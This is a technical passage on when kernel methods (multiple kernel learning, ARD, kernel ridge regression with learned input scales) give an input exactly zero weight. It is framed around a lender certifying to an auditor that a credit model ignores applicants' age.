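η_m = ‖f_m‖ / (‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_M‖)

Each weight is therefore its component's share of the total norm. Substituting these weights leaves a problem in the components alone, which is to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ (‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_M‖)²

*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) derives this equivalence for convex losses in general. The penalty is the square of the group lasso penalty. The group lasso is a version of the lasso that keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients. Squaring the penalty makes little difference, because both versions give the same path of solutions as λ varies, according to *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* (2007). That paper also studies when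 the right kernels get zero weight. If each base kernel is linear in a single input, ‖f_m‖ is the absolute value of that input's coefficient, and MKL reduces to the lasso.

### The condition for an exact zero

Let c = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, which equals the training errors divided by nλ. For each base kernel, let K_m be its matrix of similarities between past applicants, and define the score

t_m = cᵀK_m c

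The score is high when applicants who are similar under kernel m have similar errors, a pattern that kernel could help explain. Moving a small amount of weight δ from kernel a to kernel b changes the minimised objective by about λδ(t_a − t_b), so the move lowers the objective if b has the higher score. At the optimum, all kernels with positive weight share the highest score, and any kernel with a lower score has a weight of exactly zero.

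Bach, Lanckriet and Jordan derived this condition for support vector machines, a type of kernel classifier, in *Fast Kernel Learning using Sequential Minimal Optimization* (2004). They called the kernels with positive weight "support kernels".

Suppose age and postcode are uncorrelated in the lender's data, both kernels are linear, and the covariance with repayment is 0.1 for age and 0.5 for postcode. The table shows the solution under each of two penalties.

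| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on age | 0.05 | 0 |
| Coefficient on postcode | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Weight of the age kernel | 0.1 | 0 |
| Score of the age kernel | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Score of the postcode kernel | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Both columns use the same data, in which age helps to predict repayment, but the larger penalty gives age zero weight. At λ = 0.5, this happens whenever age's covariance with repayment is at most a third of postcode's. A strong enough postcode effect can therefore reduce the weight on age to zero even though the two inputs are uncorrelated.

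The linear form of ARD also uses a weighted sum of kernels, one for each feature φⱼ, and its rule for setting weights to zero involves the same score. For a feature not in the model, the squared quality factor qⱼ² equals t_j if the noise variance is nλ. ARD compares qⱼ² with the sparsity factor sⱼ, the variance that qⱼ would have by chance if the feature were useless, whereas MKL compares it with the score of the kernels already in use.

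This difference makes MKL sensitive to units. If the lender doubles the numbers in the age column, both qⱼ² and sⱼ quadruple, so ARD's decision stays the same. In MKL, the score of the age kernel rises from 0.04 to 0.16, above 0.11, and age gets a weight of about 0.02 instead of zero. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues, 2010) therefore recommends normalising the kernels first, for example so that the data have the same variance under each one. An auditor who relies on a zero from MKL needs to know how the analyst scaled the kernels.

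### Sums and products of kernels

A zero weight on age removes age from the whole product kernel that ARD uses for Gaussian processes. When kernels are summed instead, a zero weight deletes only one term, so the model can still use age through any other term that includes it.

The two forms also represent different functions. With one kernel for each input, the lender's model has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), so a given change in age shifts the score by the same amount in every postcode. This model cannot represent older applicants repaying better in some postcodes and worse in others. The opposite effects may average out, leaving the age kernel with no weight. A product kernel can represent this interaction, as can a sum that includes a kernel for both inputs together.

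Cai describes additive Gaussian processes, which add a kernel for each pair of inputs, then for each group of three, and so on. Ten inputs allow 1,023 such kernels, and each input appears in 512 of them.

### When several kernels contain the same input

Suppose the lender adds an interaction kernel, the product of the age and postcode kernels:

k = η₁k₁ + η₂k₂ + η₁₂k₁k₂

Let repayment be Y = x₁x₂ + noise, with independent inputs and linear kernels. Neither input alone covaries with repayment, so with enough data both single-input kernels get zero weight and the interaction kernel gets all the weight. The lender could truthfully report that the age kernel has zero weight, even though the fitted model, f = bx₁x₂ for some positive b, still depends on age. Each standard deviation of age raises the score by 2b for an applicant with a postcode index of 2 and lowers it by 2b for one with an index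 of −2.

An interaction kernel can even model the effect of age alone, because the product of two squared-exponential kernels can approximate any continuous function of age and postcode over a bounded range, including one that depends only on age.

To certify invariance, an auditor has to check the weight of every base kernel that takes age as an input. If all these weights are zero, neither K nor k(x) depends on age, so the proof for β₁ = 0 also applies, but it fails if any of them is positive.

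Recent applications of multiple kernel learning often use the same input in several kernels. *Multi-omics data integration for enhanced cancer subtyping via interactive multi-kernel learning* combines three types of molecular data using seven kernels, one for each type, one for each pair and one for all three. The kernel weights are non-negative and add up to one. Each data type appears in four kernels, so if the kernel for that type alone gets zero weight, the other three still need to be checked.

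Inputs can also recur because the groups overlap. Kupp, VanGordon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and integrative analysis of single-cell multiomics with scMKL*, classify cells, for example as healthy or cancerous, using one kernel for each set of related genes. Of the 4,384 genes in their 50 standard sets, 1,713 belong to more than one set. For one data set that records which regions of DNA are accessible, they use 720 groups, and 93% of the regions belong to several. If a group gets zero weight, the model does not use that group's kernel, but it may still respond to a gene or region in that group through another group's kernel.

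The ordinary group lasso has a single coefficient for each input, so even when groups overlap, setting a group's norm to zero removes every input in that group from the model. In MKL, each kernel has its own copy of the coefficients, and a zero removes only that copy. *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011) notes that the two methods are therefore not equivalent for overlapping groups, and restores the equivalence with a penalty that gives each group its own copy of the coefficients. An auditor who sees a zero for a group needs to know which penalty the software used.

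### Weights that never reach zero

Kloft and colleagues generalise MKL by replacing the limit on the sum of the weights with a limit on the sum of their powers, η₁ᵖ + … + η_Mᵖ ≤ 1. Ordinary MKL has p = 1. For p above 1, the best weight is proportional to

‖f_m‖^(2/(p+1))

and the problem is equivalent to penalising the sum of ‖f_m‖^q, where q = 2p/(p + 1) lies between 1 and 2.

The zeros disappear when q is above 1 because the penalty then grows too slowly near zero. Adding a component of tiny size ε improves the fit in proportion to ε. When q = 1, the penalty also rises in proportion to ε, so adding the component helps only if the improvement exceeds the penalty. When q is above 1, the penalty rises in proportion to ε^q, which is much smaller than ε when ε is tiny. Adding a little of the component therefore helps unless the kernel's score is exactly zero, which almost never happens with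 noisy data.

The weights also exaggerate small components. With p = 2, a component with a thousandth of another's norm gets a hundredth of the other's weight. As p grows, the weights become more equal, and in the limit the model uses the unweighted sum of the kernels.

*Regularization Strategies and Empirical Bayesian Learning for MKL* (2010) describes another compromise, elastic-net MKL, whose penalty mixes the sum of norms with the sum of squared norms. It ranges from sparse MKL to equal weights for all kernels. Some kernels can still get a weight of exactly zero as long as the penalty includes the sum of norms.

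### Sparse and non-sparse weights in practice

Models with sparse kernel weights often predict less accurately than models with non-sparse weights. Kloft and colleagues observed that sparse multiple kernel learning rarely beats trivial baselines in applications. They compared values of p, the order of the norm that constrains the kernel weights, on three biological problems.

Sparse MKL did well at predicting where in a cell a protein is found. On plant proteins, its error was 8.2%, against 11.9% for the unweighted sum of kernels. Most of the 69 kernels came in sets of 16 that measured nearly the same thing, so the model lost little by dropping some.

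The second task was to find where genes start in DNA, using five kernels. The unweighted sum beat sparse MKL at every sample size, and MKL with p = 2 did best with up to 20,000 training examples. Sparse MKL concentrated its weight on the best kernel. On their own, the five kernels had AUCs of 0.89, 0.86, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.55, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one. The kernel with an AUC of 0.74 overlapped little with the others, so it carried information they lacked.

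In the third task, predicting functional links between yeast enzymes, the unweighted sum of three kernels had an AUC of 0.83, and sparse MKL had an AUC of 0.75.

Non-sparse weights can predict better even when most inputs are useless. In a simulation with 50 inputs and 50 training examples, sparse MKL predicted best when only one input mattered. When 64% to 92% of the inputs were pure noise, the non-sparse settings p = 2 and p = 4 predicted best, although they give the noise positive weights. With 800 examples, the choice of p mattered much less. A lender who chooses p for accuracy on a small data set may therefore have no zero weights to show an auditor.

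These results also limit what can be inferred about the data from the weights. In the gene-start task, sparse MKL put little or no weight on kernels that predicted well by themselves. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025), by contrast, treats large MKL weights as a sign of which data sources are most predictive.

The strength of the penalty, λ, also affects which kernels get zero weight. Kupp and colleagues fit their model at ten values of λ, from one that keeps a single group to one that keeps them all, and report how often each group is kept. These frequencies are more informative than the zeros from a single fit.

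Some recent methods directly control how many kernels get zero weight. *Sparse Multiple Kernel Learning* (2025) argues that convex penalties do not guarantee a truly sparse solution and that methods which enforce sparsity exactly can do better. The penalty above does produce exact zeros, but the analyst cannot fix their number in advance. *Unsupervised Multi-kernel Learning for Automated Algorithm Selection* (2026) constrains how many kernels can have nonzero weight, to keep the mixture sparse and to stop it from collapsing onto a single data source. Under such constraints, a kernel may get zero weight because the limit has been reached, or keep a positive weight because the analyst ruled out a sparser solution.

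*Kernel Methods for Some Transport Equations with Application to Learning Kernels* (2026) gives an example of how unstable the selection can be. The learned weights were almost identical, about 0.091 each, before a further penalty was applied to them and the mixture was pruned. As that penalty rose from 1 to 10 to 100, the pruned model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.14 to 0.76. The sigmoid kernel was absent at a penalty of 1, had the largest weight at 10 and was absent again at 100. The kernels were different similarity functions, such as Gaussian and polynomial ones, so a zero weight removed one of these functions from the mixture, not an input.

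## Input scales learned in kernel ridge regression, and when they reach zero

In multiple kernel learning, zeros come from a penalty on the model's components. Ruan and colleagues study a model with no penalty on its relevance weights and prove that, under certain conditions, its best weights are still exactly zero on useless inputs. The weights sit inside a single kernel, as in ARD, but are fitted by minimising the penalised error of kernel ridge regression.

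The model multiplies each input by its weight and then applies a function f. For given weights β, the lowest penalised error is

J(β) = min over f of { E[(Y − f(β₁X₁, …, β_dX_d))²] + λ‖f‖² }

For fixed β, finding f is ordinary kernel ridge regression. The full learning problem also minimises J over β. The expectation E is over the whole population, so results about J describe what happens with unlimited data. Y has mean zero throughout this section.

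With continuous inputs, the sum of these weights doesn't need to be fixed, unlike in multiple kernel learning. As the weights grow, every pair of applicants looks dissimilar, so one applicant's outcome doesn't help predict another's. Ruan and colleagues prove that J then rises to E[Y²], the error of a model that predicts zero for everyone. With discrete inputs, the best weights can grow to infinity.

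### The minimal sufficient feature set

To determine which weights should be zero, Ruan and colleagues consider every set of inputs S that predicts Y as well as all the inputs together, meaning E[Y | X] = E[Y | X_S]. Let S\* be the intersection of these sets. If S\* also meets this condition, it is the minimal sufficient feature set.

If repayment is Y = x₂ + noise and ρ is below 1, the sufficient sets are {postcode} and {age, postcode}, so S\* = {postcode}. When S\* exists, the inputs outside it are exactly the predictively irrelevant ones. If a learning method always gave nonzero weights to exactly the inputs in S\*, a lender could therefore infer from a zero weight that an input is irrelevant. Below, "relevant" inputs are those in S\*, and "noise" inputs are the others.

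### Why the best weights drop noise inputs

The main theorem on global minimisers has four assumptions about the data.

1. The minimal sufficient feature set exists.
2. The relevant inputs, taken together, are statistically independent of the noise inputs, taken together.
3. The inputs have some predictive value, so E[Y | X] is not zero for everyone.
4. Every noise input varies.

The kernel must also depend only on the difference between two points, as the squared-exponential (Gaussian) and Laplace kernels do. Then for every positive λ, any weights that minimise J are zero on all noise inputs. If λ is also below some threshold λ₀, these weights are nonzero on all relevant inputs. The theorem does not give a value for λ₀, which depends on the distribution of the data.

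To prove this, suppose that age is noise and independent of postcode, and take any function f and any weights with β₁ ≠ 0.

1. Enter the same age a on every application. The model becomes f(β₁a, β₂x₂), which depends only on postcode.
2. A model with zero weight on age can produce the same predictions if it shifts f by β₁a along its first argument. The kernel depends only on differences, so the shifted function has the same norm and the same penalty.
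3. The penalised error of the frozen model is therefore at least J(0, β₂), whatever the value of a.
4. Now average over a, drawn from the distribution of ages. **This step uses independence.** People aged a have the same distribution of postcodes as everybody else, so the average error of the frozen models equals the error of the original model.
5. The penalised error of the original model is therefore at least J(0, β₂) too. This holds for every f, so J(β₁, β₂) ≥ J(0, β₂).

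Suppose repayment is x₂ + noise and f is close to x₂ + 0.3x₁ over the range of the data. Using age adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the mean squared error. Freezing age at a instead adds 0.09a², which averages 0.09 over the population but is zero at a = 0. There is always some frozen age that adds no more error than the average.

The inequality is strict unless f = 0. Equality would require almost all the frozen models to be optimal. Because the optimal function is unique, f would then have to stay the same when shifted by the gap between two ages, so it would repeat forever. Functions in these kernel spaces decay to zero far from the origin, so only f = 0 can repeat this way.

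If age and postcode are correlated, people aged a live in particular postcodes, and f(β₁a, ·) has to fit well only in those postcodes. Step 4 then fails, but Ruan and colleagues leave open whether the theorem also fails.

The threshold on λ matters for relevant inputs. Leaving one out causes an error that no choice of f can remove, while a model that keeps them all can get arbitrarily close to the best possible prediction as λ shrinks. If λ is large, the penalty may outweigh this gain in accuracy, and the best weights may be zero on relevant inputs too.

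### Points where an optimiser can stop

J is not convex, so an optimiser may not find its global minimum. In *A Variational Analysis of Kernel Learning with Learnable Linear Transformations*, Li and Ruan (2026) construct examples with a single input and several local minima, which reflect the different scales on which the target varies. In general, an optimiser is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where no small change in the weights lowers J to first order.

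For stationary points, Ruan and colleagues also assume that the noise inputs are jointly normal. Then, for every λ above zero, each stationary point either has zero weight on all noise inputs or has no predictive power.

The argument relies on age being normally distributed. In that case, 0.9 times an applicant's standardised age plus 0.44 times that of an unrelated person has the same distribution as age, because 0.9² + 0.44² ≈ 1. A model that gives weight β₁ to age therefore performs exactly like one that gives it weight 0.9β₁ and receives additional random noise. Averaging the predictions over that noise cannot increase the error, and it lowers the penalty by making the function smoother. Reducing the weight on age thus lowers J for any model that predicts something. The same holds for reductions much smaller than 10%, so a nonzero weight on age cannot be stationary.

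Real inputs often violate the assumption. On a loan form, for example, applicants' ages have a lower limit, and many inputs are yes-or-no answers. Ruan and colleagues say that the conclusion also holds in certain non-normal cases, but they have no general result.

### Self-penalisation

These theorems assume unlimited data. Jordan, Liu and Ruan (2021), in *On the Self-Penalization Phenomenon in Feature Selection*, show why a noise input's weight can be exactly zero even in a finite sample, where chance correlations might be expected to make it slightly nonzero.

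They apply each weight directly to |xⱼ − xⱼ′| or (xⱼ − xⱼ′)² in the kernel and keep it between zero and an upper bound. They optimise the weights with projected gradient descent, which resets a weight to zero whenever a step would make it negative.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a classification problem where Y is 1 or −1, each half the time. Jordan and colleagues minimise

F(β) = −E[YY′k(X, X′)]

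where (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) are two independent applicants. F is low when similar applicants tend to have the same outcome. For an exponential kernel, k is the product of a factor k_S for the relevant inputs and a factor k_N for the noise inputs. The slope of F with respect to the weight of a noise input j is then

∂F/∂βⱼ = E[YY′k_S] × E[k_N |Xⱼ − Xⱼ′|^q]

with q = 1 for the Laplace kernel and q = 2 for the Gaussian. Independence between relevant and noise inputs allows the expectation to split in two. The left factor is positive if the relevant inputs in use help to predict Y, and the right factor is positive if input j varies. The slope is therefore positive at every value of βⱼ, including zero, so gradient descent pushes the weight down to zero and holds it there. Jordan and colleagues call this self-penalisation. The push is stronger when the model predicts better.

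Linear models have no such push. In least squares, the slope of the loss with respect to a noise input's coefficient is minus the covariance between that input and the prediction errors. At the population optimum, this covariance is zero. In a finite sample, chance covariance then moves the coefficient away from zero. The lasso prevents this because its penalty adds a constant slope. Jordan and colleagues prove that least squares, the non-negative garrote and their own objective with a linear kernel are self-penalising only if the analyst adds such a penalty.

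In linear ARD, the push towards zero and the chance fluctuations that oppose it grow at the same rate as the sample grows, so more data do not help to remove useless inputs. Under self-penalisation with a nonlinear kernel, the push on a noise weight settles at a fixed positive value while the sampling error in the slope shrinks. For the classification objective, Jordan and colleagues prove that if all the weights start above zero, descent reaches zero on all noise inputs and keeps at least one other input, with probability at least 1 − exp(−cn) for some constant c.

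Their theorem for kernel ridge regression is weaker. It requires a Laplace-type kernel, initialization at β = 0, and at least one input that affects the average of Y by itself. It holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−cnλ⁸). With λ = 0.1, λ⁸ is 10⁻⁸, so unless c is very large, the bound is almost uninformative for samples smaller than about a hundred million.

The method did much better than this bound in simulations. Jordan and colleagues generated 200 observations of ten independent inputs, with Y = x₁x₂ + noise, and fitted the kernel ridge version with λ = 0.01. In all 100 repetitions, the method kept the two relevant inputs and gave the other eight a weight of zero.

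The theorems also use a broader definition of signal than S\*. Jordan and colleagues' signal set must be independent of the inputs outside it, so it can include useless inputs that are correlated with useful ones. If postcode is useful and age is irrelevant but correlated with postcode, both belong to the signal set, and the theorems do not rule out a positive weight on age.

### Sharpness and finite samples

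Self-penalisation is an example of a more general principle. When a weight v cannot be negative, small errors leave a minimum at v = 0 unchanged if the objective slopes upward there, but can move it if the objective is flat there. Suppose the objective near its minimum would be v² with unlimited data. If sampling error adds −0.1v, the minimum moves from 0 to 0.05. If the objective were 0.5v instead, the same error would give 0.4v, whose minimum is still exactly 0.

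*A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a version of the model that replaces the separate weights with a matrix U and fits f(Ux). The matrix can form weighted sums of inputs, so the question becomes how many of these sums the model uses, which is the rank of U. In place of S\*, the paper defines a predictive subspace, the smallest set of directions in the input space that predicts Y as well as all the inputs do.

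Their assumptions resemble those above. The inputs are continuous and have some predictive value, and the components of X inside and outside the predictive subspace are independent of each other. The kernel depends only on the distance between two points. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited data, the best U ignores every direction outside the subspace.

To extend this to finite samples, Chen and colleagues write the objective as a function of Σ = UᵀU. They prove that when Σ moves away from a minimum by a matrix W that involves only noise directions, the objective rises at a rate of at least κ‖W‖, for some κ above zero. They also prove that the slopes of the finite-sample objective converge to those of the population objective, uniformly over all Σ. Once the sampling error in the slopes is below κ, moving into a noise direction raises the finite-sample objective too. The probability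 that U has no more than the correct rank therefore tends to 1 as the sample grows.

Convergence of the estimates alone would not prove this, because a matrix of rank 50 can be very close to one of rank 2.

In their simulation, 300 observations had 50 independent standard normal inputs, and the target was

Y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)³ + tanh(x₁ + x₃ + x₅) + noise

Chen and colleagues used a target that depends on two combinations of inputs, and minimised the finite-sample objective with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty on U. For many values of λ, the learned matrix had rank at most 2 in a large share of the trials.

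A model can have exactly the right rank and still depend on every input. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of directions the model ignores becomes exactly right, but the directions only converge to the correct ones. The target above does not depend on x₄, yet a learned combination of rank 2 will usually include a small amount of it. An auditor could certify that this model ignores x₄ only if the fourth column of U were zero. Separate weights are better for a lender who wants a zero for age specifically.

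### When relevant inputs get zero weight

At a stationary point, a zero weight may mean that the optimiser failed to detect a relevant input. How often this happens depends on the kernel. Suppose all the weights are zero, so that the model predicts zero for everyone, and consider a small increase in the weight on age. For the two kernels, λ times the initial slope of J is

Laplace kernel: E[YY′|X₁ − X₁′|]
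Gaussian kernel: E[YY′(X₁ − X₁′)²]

The Gaussian kernel depends on the square of the weight, so the slope is with respect to β₁². A negative slope means that using age would improve the model.

When the square in the Gaussian expression is multiplied out, the terms in X₁² and X₁′² vanish because Y and Y′ have mean zero, which leaves −2(E[YX₁])². The slope is negative only if repayment is linearly correlated with age. The Laplace expression does not simplify this way, but Ruan and colleagues use Fourier analysis to prove that it is negative whenever age has a main effect, meaning that average repayment varies with age, linearly or not.

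The table gives both slopes, multiplied by λ, for independent standard normal inputs.

| Repayment | Laplace kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Y = x₁ + noise | −0.56 | −2 |
| Y = x₁² − 1 + noise | −0.28 | 0 |
| Y = x₁x₂ + noise | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the youngest and oldest applicants repay best. A Gaussian kernel does not detect this pattern to leading order, although both kernels can represent it and would fit it well if age already had a substantial weight.

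The problem can persist after the model has learned to use other inputs. Suppose that age and postcode are independent and that

Y = x₂ + (x₁² − 1) + noise

Age accounts for two-thirds of the predictable variation in repayment. With a Gaussian kernel, zero weight on age and the best weight on postcode, the slope of J with respect to β₁² is 2λ‖f‖², where f is the fitted function of postcode. The U-shaped effect of age contributes nothing to this slope because it has no linear part. Only the self-penalising push remains, and it drives the weight on age towards zero as if age were noise. Zero weight on age is therefore a local minimum of J, even with unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs.

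With a Laplace kernel, the effect of age adds a negative term proportional to 1/λ. When λ is small enough, this term outweighs the push towards zero, and an optimiser would start to use age.

Ruan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Laplace-type kernels. They assume the relevant inputs are independent of the noise inputs and of each other. Then, for any bounded range of weights, every stationary point in that range has nonzero weight on every input with a main effect, provided λ is small enough. How small λ must be depends on the range and the data.

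The fit term in ARD's gradient contains the same squared difference between inputs, so an ARD search with a squared-exponential kernel can miss a U-shaped effect of age in the same way if it starts from a very long length-scale for age.

Inputs that matter only through an interaction are harder to detect. In the last row of the table, neither age nor postcode predicts repayment by itself, so both slopes are zero and an optimiser that starts with all weights at zero never moves. Once postcode has a positive weight, the slope for age becomes negative and the optimiser increases the weight on age. Ruan and colleagues prove that, for Laplace-type kernels and small λ, a stationary point cannot leave out such an input if the weights of the inputs it interacts with are well above zero. In the simulation with Y = x₁x₂ + noise, Jordan and colleagues started every weight at 0.1, which may explain why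 the method found both inputs every time.

For some objectives, even the global optimum leaves out inputs that matter. Liu and Ruan (2024), in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, study the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures the dependence between a set of inputs and the outcome. Analysts choose the inputs or weights that maximise it. For balanced yes-or-no outcomes, the simplest version of the criterion equals −F, so maximising it is the same as minimising the classification objective above.

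Liu and Ruan construct an example with two yes-or-no inputs that are independent of each other among people with the same outcome. Suppose that postcode agrees with the outcome for 90% of applicants and age for 80%. When both inputs point to repayment, the probability of repayment is 97%, but when postcode points to repayment and age to default, it is 69%. Age clearly matters. With a Gaussian kernel, inputs coded as 1 and −1, and weights limited to the range from 0 to 1, the criterion takes these values:

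| Weight on postcode | Weight on age | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the maximum over all permitted weights. Adding age makes applicants with the same postcode but different ages look dissimilar, which lowers the criterion more than the extra information raises it. Kernel ridge regression avoids the problem at its global minimum if λ is small enough, because its objective measures prediction error directly.

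Jordan and colleagues propose a way to recover missed inputs. After each run of gradient descent, their procedure fixes the weights of the chosen inputs at the upper bound and runs the descent again on the rest. It stops when the new inputs no longer improve the objective by more than a threshold. Keeping the chosen inputs active helps the procedure detect their interactions with others. They prove that, for kernel ridge regression, the final set predicts Y as well as all the inputs do with high probability, provided that until the set is complete there is always a single input whose addition improves the prediction. The pure interaction Y = x₁x₂ + noise violates this condition at the first step.

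None of this affects the proof of invariance, but it does affect what a lender can say about the data. A lender who reports that age got zero weight should also report the kernel and the starting weights, because age could get zero weight even if it had a U-shaped effect.

### Recursive feature machines and xRFM

Recursive feature machines, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, learn input weights from the slopes of the fitted function. The algorithm fits a kernel model, computes the gradient of its predictions at each training point, and averages the outer products of these gradients to get the average gradient outer product (AGOP) matrix. It then uses this matrix to rescale the inputs and fits the model again. In the version with a separate weight for each input, the new weight depends on the average squared slope of the predictions along that input, so inputs with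 steeper slopes count for more in the next round.

Ruan and colleagues regard these methods as working on the same objective J, but the update does not follow the gradient of J. Chen and colleagues note that AGOP is not derived from an explicit minimisation principle, and that how it relates to the minima of the objective is not yet fully understood. The theorems about global minima and stationary points therefore do not establish which weights a recursive feature machine will set to zero.

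The update rule suggests that exact zeros will be rare. If age has a positive weight, the fitted function almost always has some slope along age at some training point, so the next weight is also positive. A zero weight stays at zero even if age is relevant, because a function fitted with zero weight on age is flat in age. The EM algorithm for ARD has both properties.

xRFM is a recent version for tabular data, the kind of data a lender has. Ruan and colleagues describe it as a state-of-the-art method and report that it generalises better with a Laplace kernel than with others such as the Gaussian. That fits their theory, in which the Laplace kernel detects nonlinear effects that the Gaussian kernel misses. But a better kernel does not change how the update treats a useless input, so a lender who fits xRFM should expect small weights on such inputs, not zeros.

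## The difference between a small weight and a zero

Premise 1 is that the learned weight on age is zero. Whether a kernel with length-scales can produce such a weight depends on which variables the method adjusts during the search and which objective it optimises. Cai writes that in a finite sample, ARD will essentially never give an inert input an infinite length-scale, which is equivalent to a zero weight. Jordan and colleagues, using a method that differs in both respects, found weights of exactly zero without any penalty on them.

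### Why many programs cannot reach zero

An optimiser runs for a limited number of steps, so it can return an exact zero only if it reaches one within those steps. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from convergence, in which the steps get ever closer to a solution but may never reach it. Reaching a solution in finitely many steps typically requires an objective that rises at least linearly as the search variable moves away from the solution, and a suitable algorithm, such as projected gradient descent.

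Chen and colleagues' objective can be written in terms of either the matrix U or Σ = UᵀU, and the best models are the same either way. Near those models, the objective has the necessary sharp rise in Σ but not in U. They therefore ran their experiments on Σ, where projected gradient descent can reach an exactly low rank. Standard gradient descent on U only approaches low rank, so the low ranks would have been hard to detect.

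The same thing happens with a single weight. Suppose we minimise 0.5v, where v = 1/ℓ² cannot be negative, so the minimum is at v = 0. Three optimisers start at v = 1 and take gradient steps of size 0.1, but each adjusts a different variable.

| Variable the optimiser adjusts | v after 20 steps | v after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| v, reset to zero if it turns negative | 0 | 0 |
| u, where v = u² | 0.015 | 0.0000000007 |
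| log v | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The slope with respect to v is always 0.5, so each step removes 0.05 from v until it reaches zero. The slope with respect to u is u, so each step removes a tenth of its current value. The slope with respect to log v is 0.5v, so progress slows even more as v shrinks.

Most Gaussian process software belongs in the bottom row because it adjusts the logarithms of the length-scales. A program that adjusts the inverse length-scale 1/ℓ belongs in the middle row, because zero is a permitted value but gradient steps do not produce exactly zero.

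Cao, Guinness and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Gaussian-process regression and variable selection using Vecchia approximations*, compared two optimisers on simulated data with 10,000 observations, five relevant inputs and up to 95 useless ones. A standard optimiser that adjusts the logarithms of the parameters gave none of the useless inputs a weight of zero. Their own optimiser, which adjusts 1/ℓ² directly, gave all of them a weight of exactly zero. It approximates the objective by a quadratic, minimises that along one input at a time, and stops at zero whenever the minimum lies at a negative value of 1/ℓ².

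### Whether the objective holds a weight at zero

Both these optimisers worked with a penalty on the weights. Without a penalty, maximising the marginal likelihood does not reliably keep a useless input's weight at zero, even if the optimiser can reach zero.

Let E be the matrix of derivatives of the covariance C with respect to v = 1/ℓⱼ², evaluated at v = 0. The slope of the log marginal likelihood there is

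½ cᵀEc − ½ tr(C⁻¹E)

with c = C⁻¹y, as before. If input j is useless and the rest of the model is correct, y has covariance C, so the matrix ccᵀ averages C⁻¹CC⁻¹ = C⁻¹. The two terms then cancel on average. The complexity penalty pushes a useless input's weight down while the weight is positive, but at zero the average push is gone and chance decides the sign of the slope. In some samples the slope is positive, and the best weight is then above zero. More data do not cure this, just as they do not cure it in linear ARD.

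Unlike the log marginal likelihood, the kernel ridge objective has no determinant term. For n observations, Chen and colleagues write it as λyᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y, which is the fit term of the log marginal likelihood multiplied by −2λ, with an assumed noise variance of nλ. Without the determinant term, self-penalisation still holds a noise weight at zero when the noise inputs are independent of the relevant ones. The exact zeros that Jordan and colleagues found therefore depend on the objective as well as on the search variable, so an analyst cannot expect the same zeros from ARD just by changing the variable.

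Cao and colleagues add a bridge penalty, proportional to the square root of each inverse length-scale, to drive weights to zero. The penalty's slope with respect to 1/ℓ² is infinite at zero, so zero is a local optimum for every input, however useful, and an input whose weight reaches zero by accident cannot return. To avoid this, they also use a version whose slope at zero stays finite for inputs that recently had a positive weight.

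The full algorithm starts with a penalty strong enough to exclude every input and then weakens it in stages. At each stage, it tries a few excluded inputs that are expected to give the steepest improvement. It stops when a new input reduces the error on held-out data by less than 1%. In a test with 1,000 inputs, of which five mattered, the algorithm found all five. It also kept one useless input when the inputs were independent and none when every pair had a correlation of 0.9.

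That result is encouraging for a lender with correlated inputs, but the task was easy. Cao and colleagues drew the data from the same kind of model they fitted, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 1 for the signal. Repayment is much harder to predict. Also, if age would reduce the error by only 0.5%, the stopping rule may leave its weight at exactly zero.

### Rules that turn small weights into a yes or no

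When software reports only positive weights, analysts need a rule for deciding which inputs count as irrelevant. Cai lists several such rules and says that the choice among them matters and is somewhat arbitrary.

The simplest rule is a fixed cutoff. In Cai's demonstration, the inverse length-scales were about 0.59 for the useful input and 0.007 for the inert one. A cutoff of 0.1 separates them, while a cutoff of 0.005 keeps both. The weights also depend on units. If a lender records age in decades instead of years, the length-scale falls by a factor of ten and the weight rises tenfold. Standardising the inputs removes this problem but makes each weight depend on how much its input varies in the training data.

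No cutoff is right for every data set. In *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes*, Dance and Paige (2021) needed a cutoff to compare ARD with their own method. They tried five values between 0.01 and 1 and reported the one that selected inputs best. They could identify it only because they had simulated the data and knew which inputs mattered, so a lender working with real data could not choose a cutoff this way.

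Another rule sorts the weights and drops those below the largest gap. This works well when the weights form two clear clusters. Otherwise, the result can depend on how the analyst measures a gap. For weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.001, the largest difference is between the first two, so the rule keeps one input. The largest ratio is between the last two, so on a logarithmic scale the rule keeps three.

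Cai prefers a rule from Linkletter and colleagues, who add an artificial input known to be inert and use its weight as a noise floor. The floor adapts to the data and the model, but the analyst still has to decide how far above it a weight must be. If a useless input behaves just like the artificial one, it has an even chance of getting the larger weight. With 19 artificial inputs, its chance of getting the largest weight is 1 in 20.

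Correlation undermines this comparison. A random artificial input and a shuffled copy of the age column are both unrelated to postcode. Real ages are correlated with postcode, so the noise floor set by the artificial and shuffled inputs may not apply to a useless age input. Knockoffs, by contrast, are artificial inputs that preserve the correlations.

All these rules get harder to apply as the number of inputs grows. Cai simulated 150 observations with three relevant inputs of decreasing strength and added more and more inert ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest were still well above the rest, but the weakest was barely above the noise floor. A cutoff would then either miss it or let in some of the inert inputs.

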